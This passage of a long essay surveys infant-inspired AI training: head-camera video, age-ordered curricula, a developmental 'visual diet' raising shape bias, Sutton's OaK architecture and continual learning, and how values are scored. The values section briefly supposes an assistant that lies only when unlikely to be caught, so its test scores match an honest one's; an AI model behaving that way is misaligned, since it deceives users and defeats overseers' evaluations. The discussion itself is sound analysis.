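Aw and colleagues discuss Sutton's essay directly, arguing that scale is enough when data is plentiful, that built-in structure is the right choice when data is limited, and that search could discover such structure. Here, however, people wrote the programs. The one for finding objects relies on the idea that the parts of an object move together, and Sutton lists objects among the things to leave out. This is very little built-in knowledge, and the network learned everything else from video. It is unclear whether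 this knowledge remains useful at scale. Aw and colleagues trained their own model on about 7,000 hours of varied video, but did not train the competing models on the same collection.

The model also leaves out much of what a toddler can do. It doesn't learn names or categories, and it works with only two frames at a time, so it can't keep track of a hidden toy.

### Playing the video in order of age

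An infant's view changes as the infant learns to sit, crawl and walk. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* describes what infants see in the early months as slow scenes, often dominated by faces, ceilings and other large, stable things. Objects and actions fill more of the view later.

In 2023 Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues tested whether training networks on inf videos in order of age helps them learn, in *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*. They used about 40 hours of video from each of three age groups: 2 to 4 months, 6 to 8 months and 10 to 12 months. Networks trained on the groups from youngest to oldest did best at classifying actions and movements in other videos, and those trained in reverse order did worst. Two other learning methods showed the same pattern, with smaller differences.

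The researchers then selected frames with similar amounts of detail, or used still frames to remove differences in speed. Both changes narrowed the gap between the two orders, so the benefit probably came from starting with slow, simple scenes. But the order mattered less as training got longer, as in Wu's experiments with image classifiers, so the gain seems to shrink as compute increases.

Aw and colleagues found no clear benefit from age order. They trained their model on one child's video in a single pass from youngest to oldest, shuffling clips only within periods of up to a day, and the model did about as well as it did with ordinary training. The two results are compatible, since these recordings began at nine months and missed the slow early period. The single-pass result also supports general methods, because it suggests that a network can learn from experience roughly as it arrives.

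*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* reports a result more favourable to the developmental approach. Networks trained on infant-like visual input before standard training recognised objects and judged depth better than networks given only standard training.

### What might be missing

General learners have therefore learned more from a small fraction of a child's experience than strong nativists would have expected. They still do much worse than children, especially at recognising new examples of things and learning their names. More video may close part of this gap, but researchers have also tested several features of childhood that ordinary training leaves out.

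Several studies have tested whether networks learn better from a child's viewpoint than from an adult's. Sheybani and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Bambach and colleagues in which a network learned to classify objects better from images recorded by toddlers than from images recorded by adults in the same surroundings. This may be because objects were larger in the toddlers' images and stood out more from the background. In *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, Tsutsui and Crandall (2021) found that children's views of objects were more diverse than adults', and that imitating this diversity produced better image classifiers, even for ordinary pictures. Orhan and Lake found no advantage for child video over adult video, perhaps because their recordings covered everyday life instead of only play with toys. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports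 Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) also uses the toddler's gaze, cropping each frame around the point where the toddler was looking.

Another candidate is combining sight with language. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) found that pictures helped models learn some aspects of word meaning from small amounts of text. With reasonably large amounts, models trained on text alone matched or outperformed those that also had pictures, which is the kind of fading gain Sutton describes. Lin and colleagues also found that training on pictures and words together rarely improved a network's vision or language separately, and often made them worse.

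Lin and colleagues suggest that future models should use gaze and pointing to work out what people are talking about, follow references to earlier events, and connect words with actions. Head-camera video can help with the first two. It is less useful for action, because the child has already decided what to pick up and where to look. A network learning from the video can't move the cup or the table to work out which one "cup" refers to, so testing the role of action properly would take a robot or a simulated infant.

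## Blurred early vision and robustness

Head-camera video is much sharper than what a baby sees. Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast and weakly coloured world, which becomes clearer over months and years. Some researchers think this poor start makes human vision robust, so that people can still recognise a dog in fog, a bad photograph or a rough sketch. If they are right, a network that begins with the same limits should become more robust too.

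### The cataract hypothesis

Some children are born with cataracts and have surgery only years later. Their sight sharpens almost at once, but they often have lasting trouble recognising faces. One explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning faces. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed instead that the children's sight was too sharp when they began to see. A newborn can't make out small details, so its visual system has to learn how the parts of a face are arranged. A child who starts with sharp sight can rely on details and may never learn this properly.

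The National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018) describes a test of this idea on convolutional networks trained to recognise faces. Blurred pictures made units in the network draw on larger areas of the image, and these areas stayed large when sharp pictures followed. Networks trained on blurred and then sharp pictures did best. Those trained in the opposite order did poorly, and those trained only on sharp pictures did worse still.

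Blur doesn't always help, since the artificial cataract described earlier did lasting damage to an image classifier. Any benefit must depend on how strong the blur is and how long it lasts.

### Measuring shape bias

Shape bias measures how often a classifier follows shape rather than texture when the two disagree. The test uses cue-conflict pictures, which combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. For that picture, "aeroplane" counts as a shape choice, "elephant" counts as a texture choice, and any other answer is excluded.

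shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

Suppose a network labels 1,000 of these pictures, and its label matches the shape in 150, the texture in 350 and neither in 500. Its shape bias is 150/(150 + 350), or 0.30. Most networks score between 0.2 and 0.4, while adults average about 0.96 and four-year-olds about 0.90.

The shape-bias score can be misleading, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that chooses the shape for 8% of pictures and the texture for 2% scores 0.80, the same as one that chooses them for 80% and 20%, although the second recognises far more. The score can also rise just because a network has become worse at recognising textures. Many of the 1,280 pictures in the standard test are unclear even to people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's answers about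 the textures scored only 0.29, compared with 0.80 on a cleaner set that Kim and colleagues made.

### A visual diet from birth to 25

The most ambitious test of the hypothesis comes from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They collected measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 and fitted curves for sharpness, contrast and colour. Each pass through the training pictures corresponds to an age, and the software degrades the pictures to match:

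1. **Blur.** The width of the blur in pixels is σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x), where w is the width of the picture and x is the sharpness of sight. Someone with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet from a thing that a person with normal sight can make out at 600. For a picture 100 pixels wide, σ is 4 at 20/600 and 0.13 at the normal 20/20.
2. **Contrast.** The software splits the picture into broad and fine waves of light and dark. It deletes every wave whose power is below T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1). Here P is the power of the strongest wave, C is contrast sensitivity from 0 to 1, t is age in months, and β and λ are settings that the researchers chose. With β = 0.0001 and C = 0, a young network loses every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. When C reaches 1, it loses nothing.
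3. **Colour.** The software mixes a grey copy with the original, as (1 − S) × grey + S × colour, and S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

Lu and colleagues mainly used ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They trained it to name objects in either 280,000 or 1.5 million photographs, making 300 passes through the set. Their three schedules differed in contrast settings and in how fast the network's simulated age increased. On the mild schedule, the age rose by four months per pass and reached 25 years after 75 passes. It reached 25 years after 150 passes on the medium schedule and after all 300 on the strong one. They tested every network on undegraded pictures.

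| Training | Shape bias, 280,000 photographs | Shape bias, 1.5 million photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Mild schedule | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Medium schedule | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Strong schedule | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The gain hardly changed when the training set grew fivefold. This suggests it may last as datasets grow, though fivefold is a very short range. Shape bias also rose in eight other network designs, including Vision Transformers.

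More shape bias tended to reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. With the larger dataset, the medium schedule lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. The mild schedule instead raised accuracy slightly, from 63.0% to 65.0%.

Lu and colleagues then damaged the test pictures in 16 ways, including noise, blur, snow and compression. When the damage was severe, the network trained on the medium schedule was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one on pictures with noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on those with poor image quality.

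Lu's network also did better against adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to make a network fail. Under the strongest version of one standard attack, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the ordinary network. But the attack was weak, changing no pixel by more than a thousandth of the full range of brightness, about a quarter of one step in an ordinary digital picture. Networks that train on adversarial examples resist such attacks well, but they did worse than Lu's network on random noise and took 4.6 times as long to train.

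Shape bias alone can be misleading, so a further test used scenes in which elements such as buildings or clouds together form the outline of a guitar or a cat. After training on ImageNet, the network on the strong schedule identified the hidden shape 36% of the time, compared with 9% for an ordinarily trained network. Unlike the strong schedule, the mild one doesn't reduce accuracy, but its network identified the shape only 16% of the time, slightly less often than a large Vision Transformer with ordinary training.

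Lu and colleagues also report that their network beat GPT-4o (15%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (21%) on this test. They write that they told these models to look for the shape, but the prompt in their methods section only asks for one of 1,000 ImageNet categories. A model that named the scenery followed that prompt correctly, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether it could see the guitar.

### Which parts of the diet matter

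To check whether the order mattered, Lu and colleagues trained networks on the same range of degraded pictures with the ages shuffled. After a simulated age of 20 months, the network trained in age order kept a markedly higher shape bias. This is better evidence for a developmental order than most of the curriculum studies offer, because both networks saw the same kinds of degraded pictures.

They also tried the three limits separately and in combination:

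| Limits during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Blur | 0.41 |
| Blur and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Most of the gain came from contrast, while blur, the subject of the cataract hypothesis, contributed little by itself. Lu and colleagues explain that strong, broad patterns of light and dark carry an object's overall structure and faint ones carry little more than texture, so deleting the faint ones leaves the outline.

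The result is a weaker argument for copying infants than it first appears. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast filter only roughly approximates a baby's sight. They tried 48 combinations of settings on the smaller dataset and chose three that balanced shape bias against accuracy in different ways. An engineer who had never thought about babies might have come up with a filter that removes faint detail. But the idea of gradually relaxing the filter came from infant development, and results from the shuffled networks suggest that it helped.

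*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* gives some independent support. Its networks learned without labels from images that became sharper and more colourful in five stages over the first 30% of training. But the method also trained the networks to represent neighbouring video frames similarly, even after the early limits on sharpness and colour had ended, so some of its advantage over standard training may come from the use of video. It also had no separate limit on contrast, so it doesn't test the part of Lu's visual diet that mattered most.

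### Shape bias without a childhood

Very large networks have reached a similar shape bias without training on images in stages. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, trained ViT-22B on about four billion labelled images. One version had a shape bias of 0.87, between the values for Lu's medium and strong schedules. ViT-22B also scored 83.7% on a standard set of corrupted photographs, compared with 70.1% for a much smaller Vision Transformer.

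ViT-22B trained on four billion images, about 2,700 times as many as Lu's larger dataset. It went through them about three times, while Lu's networks went through theirs 300 times, so it processed roughly 11.5 billion picture views against their 450 million, or 26 times as many. Each view also took far more calculation in ViT-22B, which has hundreds of times as many parameters as ResNet-50. The diet clearly takes less computation to produce shape bias, but ViT-22B got it without losing ordinary accuracy.

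Making a system larger doesn't always increase its shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) compared models that answer questions about pictures and found no clear relationship between their shape bias and the size of the language model inside them. The largest models overall were not the most shape-biased.

The kind of training can matter more than size. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested models that generate pictures from text. To classify a picture with a diffusion model, the most common type, they added noise to the picture and had the model restore it several times, each time with a different description, such as "a bad photo of a dog". The description that gave the closest restoration was the answer. The diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion had shape biases of 0.99 and 0.93, and Parti,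 a generator of another type, had 0.92. Their training included nothing like an infancy. Imagen's score is higher than the one Lu and colleagues later claimed as the strongest reliance on shape reported to date.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that diffusion models' shape bias came from the noise used in training. These models learn by restoring noisy pictures, and noise hides fine texture more than overall shape. When they added this kind of noise to the training pictures of an ordinary ResNet-50, its shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.57, with no loss of accuracy on a broad set of distorted pictures. Adding noise during testing as well raised the shape bias to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on the distorted pictures from 56% to 43%.

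Random noise therefore gives a network some of what the diet gives it, without a schedule or a theory of childhood. Both methods probably work because they obscure fine detail, so the network has to learn from shape. Lu's ordered schedule produced higher scores than the noise, but nobody seems to have compared the two with the same data and settings.

Nobody seems to have tried the diet on billions of images. The largest trial used 1.5 million, and *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* used videos of about 4,500 objects and some 35,000 frames from a child's camera. A larger trial would be fairly easy to run, because the diet changes only how the software prepares each picture and needs no extra human work as the data grows. Accuracy on badly damaged pictures would be a more informative measure of success than shape bias, because a network that already scores 0.87 on shape bias has little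 room to improve before it reaches the human score of 0.96.

### Simple visual mistakes in leading models

The best models of late 2026 still make mistakes on picture questions that most people would find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 elementary questions, some with pictures and some in text alone, grouped into families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

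On an exam built by Kelly and colleagues, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%. Much of this drop comes from random errors adding up, because a model that makes them 3% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. The exam probably overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because it consists of questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

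The exam shows a weakness in perception, but not that an infant-like start would fix it. The models' mistakes also seem different from those that Lu's diet reduced. Counting mugs requires keeping track of which ones have steam, and a preference for shape over texture doesn't obviously help with that. A network whose early training lacked colour or fine detail might even do worse on the neon sign.

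*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on another set of visual puzzles. It attributed 53% to perception, including errors about size, geometry and orientation. Another 41% came from failing to infer something out of sight, such as the number of objects behind an obstacle, and 5% came from faulty logic. When five or more models failed the same puzzle, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. The models may share a flaw in how they learned to see, but their similar architectures and kinds of training data could also explain the shared failures.

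More scale may remove many of these errors. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted curves to the results of five series of models and estimated the error that would remain if both the model and the amount of visual detail it received grew without limit. In 72% of the fits for perception tasks, the error fell to almost zero. In 20%, it levelled off at 0.20 or higher. A change in visual training would be most worth trying on the tasks where error levelled off this high, and adding random noise is as reasonable a candidate as imitating an infant's visual input.

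## Sutton's own proposal for a machine that learns as infants do

Most of these designs are based on ideas from psychology, such as built-in knowledge of objects, graded lessons and blurred early vision. Sutton, whose essay people cite against all of them, also favours a child-like machine, but his would start with almost no knowledge, try things, see what happened and never stop learning. Of the six ingredients of developmental design, he wants exploration and sees little need for the rest. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such a machine.

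### Infants without lessons

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel from September 2025, Patel suggested that children first learn by imitation. "No, of course not," Sutton replied. He sees babies waving their hands and moving their eyes around without anyone giving them examples of the right movements. He thinks animals learn in two basic ways, by predicting what will happen and by trying things to get what they want. School comes much later, he argued, and squirrels learn without it. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

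Patel answered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody in the Arctic can work out alone how to find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small thing on top of trial and error.

They partly disagreed about what counts as imitation. In supervised learning, the learner receives the correct output for each input. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 conversation, Sutton points out that a child who hears the word "Paris" receives a sound, but not the muscle movements that produce it. Javed adds that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy disagrees with Sutton about much else but agrees on this point. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he compares supervised learning to operating an animal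 by remote control, which almost never happens in nature.

Caregivers still have an important role in this account, because the child finds the movements by trial and error but is aiming for a sound that an adult supplied. Sutton conceded to Patel that infants may want to make the same sounds as adults. His argument is convincing about how children learn to move, but much less so about how they learn what is worth saying or doing.

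Sutton likes to quote Turing's wish for a machine that learns from experience. Turing expected people to do much of the teaching, but Sutton's machine would mostly teach itself. Part of its reward would come from improving its understanding of its surroundings, similar to the learning-progress reward in Oudeyer's robots.

### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed call their main argument for lifelong learning the big world hypothesis. The world contains many other minds, each about as complex as the learner's own, so no learner can model all of it. Even two identical machines could not fully model each other. Every mind therefore has to use approximations, and the best ones depend on which part of the world it is in. A new employee, for example, has to find out what a particular client likes, which no training course could have covered.

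Sutton considers language models a positive example of the bitter lesson because learning from the internet let developers use far more computation than before. He calls the result an amazing breakthrough in the use of language, which he estimates is 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He also considers them a negative example because they learn from a finite supply of text written by people, and he expects systems that gather their own experience to overtake them.

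In effect, Sutton thinks language models will resemble the designed learner in the worked example, with a head start from human knowledge but a floor on their error. Nobody has measured such a floor, though, and Sutton is less certain than his admirers. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes him saying "we just have to see" whether something else supersedes language models. He also told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

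Developers who run short of human text can train on synthetic data, which programs or other models generate. Sutton calls this "a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Javed objects that human experts have to decide which synthetic data is good, so the number of experts limits how far the method can scale. When Sonya Huang of Sequoia pointed out that newer self-driving companies train largely in simulation, he replied that engineers have to keep correcting those simulators, whereas he wants agents to build and correct their own.

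The objection about experts is weaker than it was a few years ago, because machines now do some of the experts' work. Qiushi Engine, for instance, improved its BabyLM model by itself.

### Raising one machine and copying it

Sutton thinks that being able to copy a digital mind would make up for how slowly a machine might learn by living, which was Bryson's worry about Cog. Every new child has to learn about the world from the beginning, but an AI could do it once and pass on what it learned. He told Patel that this would be "a huge savings" and much more important than learning from people. In the Sequoia conversation he said that developers would likewise copy a trained robot and let it go on learning.

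The time and money spent raising the first machine would then be spread over every copy. If raising the first machine takes U hours and setting up each copy takes c hours, then N machines take an average of U/N + c hours each. Suppose the first machine needs 20 years of round-the-clock experience, or about 175,000 hours. Shared among a million copies, that comes to about ten and a half minutes each. A patient human teacher would be far too expensive for one robot, but could be well worth the money if a million robots shared the expense.

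Even with copying, the first machine would still take 20 years unless it learned faster than a child or pooled experience from many bodies. Developers also rarely get a design right the first time, and each major change might require a new upbringing. Javed says that developers could not start updating an existing language model with Oak Lab's algorithms, because the algorithms have to learn how to learn from the start. The same would presumably apply whenever Oak Lab changed its own algorithms.

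Copying gives Sutton's machine an advantage over animals, but not over language models, whose developers already train a network once and run many copies. The AI researcher Quintin Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the members of each generation learn throughout their lives and then die. Culture saves some of what people learn, but each child has to absorb it again.

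Getting knowledge back from the copies could be harder than making them. Sutton imagines an AI sending a copy to study Indonesia and then absorbing what it learned. He warns that this knowledge could carry viruses or hidden goals, and that a mind could lose itself by absorbing it. Companies that train robot foundation models avoid part of this problem by pooling recordings, but their robots do not each keep learning separately.

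### The OaK architecture

Sutton's design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), builds on four parts that he described to Patel. Perception works out the current situation, a policy chooses what to do, a value function predicts how much reward is coming, and a transition model predicts what each action will lead to. The value function lets the machine learn before it knows the final outcome. For example, a chess player who captures a piece becomes more confident of winning, and that rise immediately rewards the move.

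NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, adds that every part learns continually and that the machine creates new abstractions in five steps. In his MIT lecture, Sutton illustrated this kind of learning with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy. With a rattle, the steps might go like this:

1. **Feature construction.** The baby comes to recognise the rattling sound as a distinct thing.
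2. **Subtask.** It sets itself the problem of making the sound again.
3. **Option.** It learns a way of behaving that solves the problem, such as grasping and shaking the rattle, and when to stop.
4. **Model.** It learns what this behaviour leads to, for instance that its father looks round.
5. **Planning.** When it wants his attention, it can choose to shake the rattle without planning each movement of its arm.

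The machine can then build further features on these, so complex skills grow out of simpler ones, as developmental researchers have long wanted. But nobody sets the stages or tells the machine which problems to work on.

Sutton hopes the core of such a mind will fit into about five pages of code and contain nothing specific to the world. OaK may still include more human knowledge than he admits. In 2019 he warned against building in "how we think we think", but The Tech reports that he defends having the agent set its own problems as an insight into "what our mental life is like". He can reply that the five steps are a method and contain no facts about the world. But they are also a psychological theory, and if useful abstractions do not arise this way, more compute may not make up for the mistake.

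Sutton and Javed describe babies as an inspiration and not a constraint, so they could presumably drop a step that didn't work. Testing whether a step works would require much larger experiments than any they have shown.

### What Sutton's group has shown so far

Sutton said in May 2026 that he couldn't show large examples of OaK, mainly because reliable continual learning doesn't exist yet. Neural networks that keep training tend to either overwrite what they learned earlier or gradually lose their ability to learn anything new.

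To prevent overwriting, Sutton wants each connection to have its own learning rate, which he calls a step size. Most connections would change very slowly and so keep their knowledge. He published a method for setting these rates, called IDBD, in 1992. *Learning to Forget* (2026) gives the algorithm for a simple predictor that multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. After each prediction, the algorithm calculates the error δ, which is the correct answer minus the prediction, and updates four quantities for every input:

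- βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ·δ·xᵢ·hᵢ
- αᵢ ← exp(βᵢ)
- wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ·δ·xᵢ
- hᵢ ← hᵢ·[1 − αᵢ·xᵢ²]⁺ + αᵢ·δ·xᵢ

Here αᵢ is the learning rate, θ is a small constant, and the plus sign means that negative values in the brackets become zero. The quantity hᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight. If the latest error pushes the weight in the same direction as those changes, the weight has been moving too slowly, and its learning rate rises. If the errors keep reversing the last change, the rate falls.

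Suppose two weights start with a learning rate of 0.01. Each example adds 0.05 to the β of the weight for a useful input and subtracts 0.05 from the β of the weight for a noisy one. After 50 examples, the first learning rate is about 0.12 and the second about 0.0008, so the predictor learns about 150 times faster from the useful input than from the noisy one.

Oak Lab's first research post describes a version for neural networks, NetworkIDBD. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own*, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in the lab's tests, while the standard training method also learned the noise. This result is encouraging for one component, but it doesn't show that a large network could learn for years without forgetting.

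Sutton's group developed continual backpropagation to keep a network able to learn, and published it in *Nature*. Ordinary training starts with random weights, but their variety gradually disappears. The new algorithm occasionally gives a little-used unit new random weights. Sutton hopes to combine this with separate learning rates within a couple of years.

BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, without storing or replaying data. Javed says this is impossible today, because just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton expects efficiency to improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts now would need 20 then. This assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months for the whole decade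 and that someone can build the 2,000-watt version.

Javed also expects the new methods to do worse than current ones before they do better. That could be true, since the general learner in the worked example also starts well behind. But then poor early results would not count against OaK. Only measurements at several scales could show whether it was catching up, and none exist yet for the full design.

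### Zebras, genomes and the head start

Karpathy doubts that anything can learn the way Sutton wants. People offer AlphaZero and animals as proof that it is possible. AlphaZero taught itself Go without human games, but he thinks Go is too simple and closed for us to infer much about the real world from it. He also does not think animals start from nothing. A baby zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it could not do if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random.

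Karpathy concludes that evolution gives animals a powerful starting point, which learning then adjusts. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on internet text instead, which he calls "our crappy evolution". He describes the resulting systems as ghosts, imperfect replicas of humanity's documents, rather than animals. In an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he says developers should try to make them more animal-like over time.

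The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that much of what animals can do comes from wiring laid down by their genes. The genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so it has to contain compact rules for building one. Pretraining is therefore an odd substitute for evolution, because it fills a network with specific content, such as French vocabulary and the dates of battles, that no genome contains.

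The zebra is also a poor guide to people, who take about a year to walk. *Helpless Infants Are Learning a Foundation Model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) suggests that the helpless months are a kind of pretraining, in which babies learn general things about the world that make later learning easier. If so, language model developers have unintentionally copied a feature of infancy, although their models learn from text that people wrote rather than from their own senses, as babies do.

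Sutton could accept this account of infancy, since prediction is one of his two basic ways of learning. Innate wiring is harder to reconcile with an agent that contains nothing specific to the world, though he says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Copying would let later machines inherit what earlier ones had learned, but the first machine would still need a way to start. Doncieux and colleagues observed that a robot arm moving at random hardly ever touches anything, so it faces the same problem as the zebra.

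### Are language models a dead end?

The Tech reports that Sutton has called language models and large-scale pretraining a "dead end" for superintelligence. In 2026, though, language models further trained with reinforcement learning proved major open conjectures. They had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad when Patel interviewed Sutton in 2025.

These results fit Sutton's account of discovery better than one might expect. In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a June 2026 speech, Sutton says that discovery requires generating many possibilities, evaluating them and keeping the best. A model that only imitates can generate possibilities but cannot evaluate them. He makes exceptions for systems such as AlphaProof and Claude Code, and acknowledges that developers have extended some language models beyond imitation. Mathematics suits such systems because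 a proof either works or doesn't. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real* calls it an open question how far this extends beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

The theorems are harder to reconcile with Sutton's 2025 interview, because the models that proved them started as language models trained by imitation. Patel had proposed that imitation could give a model a useful starting point for learning from experience. Sutton rejected this because he thinks a model without a goal has no standard for judging whether its knowledge is true, and he said that language models were "starting in the wrong place".

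*Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025) goes further and argues that imitation is itself reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model guesses the next token and is rewarded for how well it predicted. This is partly right, but the model's guess never affects which token comes next, so it doesn't learn the consequences of its actions. Patel is more persuasive when he compares human text to fossil fuels, a comparison he borrows from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Fossil fuels will run out, but society needed them to get from water wheels to solar panels.

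Sutton told Patel that mathematics was a special case because its consequences can be calculated, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. Robots are therefore a better test, and learning from humans first has helped them too. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, for example, learned from human demonstrations before it improved through its own practice.

Language models could still reach a ceiling later. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, was stronger than AlphaGo, which began with them. Sutton credits the absence of human knowledge. Patel notes that AlphaZero also used much more compute, and thinks that human data eventually stops helping but does no harm. The two programs differ in too many ways for the comparison to settle this disagreement. Patel expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build successors based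 on Sutton's vision. Calling language models a "dead end" is therefore too strong, but systems that learn from experience could still overtake them.

### Weights that stay fixed

Sutton's other complaint is that a language model stops learning once its developer releases it. The theorems that models have proved are not evidence against this, because proving a theorem normally leaves a model's weights unchanged.

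A model with fixed weights can still adapt in other ways. Karpathy points out that models learn from examples in their context, the text they can currently read, and can keep notes in files for later. These methods may be enough to learn a client's preferences, so the big world hypothesis does not prove that the weights have to change. Javed accepts that some learning can happen in context, but thinks deeper changes need new weights. He describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk, then learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. Written notes seem unlikely to let a robot relearn a skill in this way.

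Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is one exception to the rule about fixed weights, because it updates its autocomplete model with data from its users. Javed counts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because the company has to combine data from many people. A user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's preferences.

Continual learning also needs a richer signal than the rewards language models usually get. Patel estimates that a model gets roughly one bit of information from an episode that may run to tens of thousands of tokens, because the reward shows only whether it succeeded. Turing saw much the same problem with teaching by rewards and punishments alone. Sutton proposes that an agent also learn from everything it senses, by updating its transition model.

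The closest equivalent for a language model would be to train it on every token it encounters. Researchers have told Patel that the simplest version of this works badly, but he thinks a model might learn to choose material and train itself on it. If that works, developers could add lifelong learning to existing models. If Javed is right that this ability has to develop from the start of training, they would need to start over. They could still use human knowledge, because Javed wants his agents to encounter human culture as part of their experience.

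## Upbringing and the formation of values

Sutton's machine learns by pursuing reward, but somebody has to decide what counts as reward. A machine could explore well, keep learning and still treat people badly. Many people who would rather raise an AI than train one hope that a good upbringing would prevent this. A follower of Sutton may answer that moral lessons are just more human knowledge, which scale will make unnecessary, but that assumes his argument applies to values.

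### Why good character has no agreed score

Sutton's four fields each have an agreed score, which a program can use to check its attempts. Good character has no such score, because people disagree about what it requires, for instance whether a doctor should soften a bad diagnosis. It also matters most in rare or new situations, which nobody can practise millions of times as AlphaZero practised Go. Finally, the same behaviour can come from different motives, which makes no difference in chess, where checkmate wins whatever went on inside the program. But an assistant that never lies during testing may be honest, or it may lie only when it is unlikely to be caught, and its test scores would be the same either way.

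Sutton's argument concerns how to reach a goal, so it can't tell anyone which goal to set.

Developers can reply that they have built a partial way to score responses. A preference model is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response people would prefer. Developers also write down principles, as Anthropic does in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. According to *Claude's Constitution, with Amanda Askell* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), the document runs to 20,000 words, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning. A language model can compare any response with such a document, so a developer can grade as many responses as its computing budget allows.

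This kind of training can work well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training didn't cover, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

But the score depends on how well the judge recognises good conduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used Anthropic's preference model to select examples of good conduct in ethical dilemmas. This worked even less well than asking a language model to remove the examples of bad conduct. They think the preference model was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in those situations.

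*Formal Raising* goes further and writes the score as a computer program. Its sample ranking gives protecting life a priority of 100 and truthfulness 50. Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth breaks the rule about protecting life, and lying breaks the rule about truthfulness. The program compares the two actions at the highest priority where they differ, so it chooses the lie without a special exception.

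The same sample treats non-discrimination as a rule that overrides all the others. The program would therefore rank an action that endangers a life above one that discriminates, which few people would accept in every case. The ranking is only an illustration, but anyone who writes a complete scoring system for ethics is likely to get similar surprises. The program also can't determine whether a remark is manipulative, so something else has to make that judgement, the hardest one, before the scoring starts.

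More compute can help a model better meet a written standard, and perhaps help a judge better apply it, but people still have to write the standard and notice when it is wrong.

### Chiang, Goertzel and Gopnik on raising an AI

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gives the most pessimistic view of shortcuts. His novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about Ana Alvarado, who spends years raising a digital being called Jax. Near the end, Ana decides that the common sense people get from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". *On Incompressibility*, an essay about the novella, takes its thesis from this conclusion.

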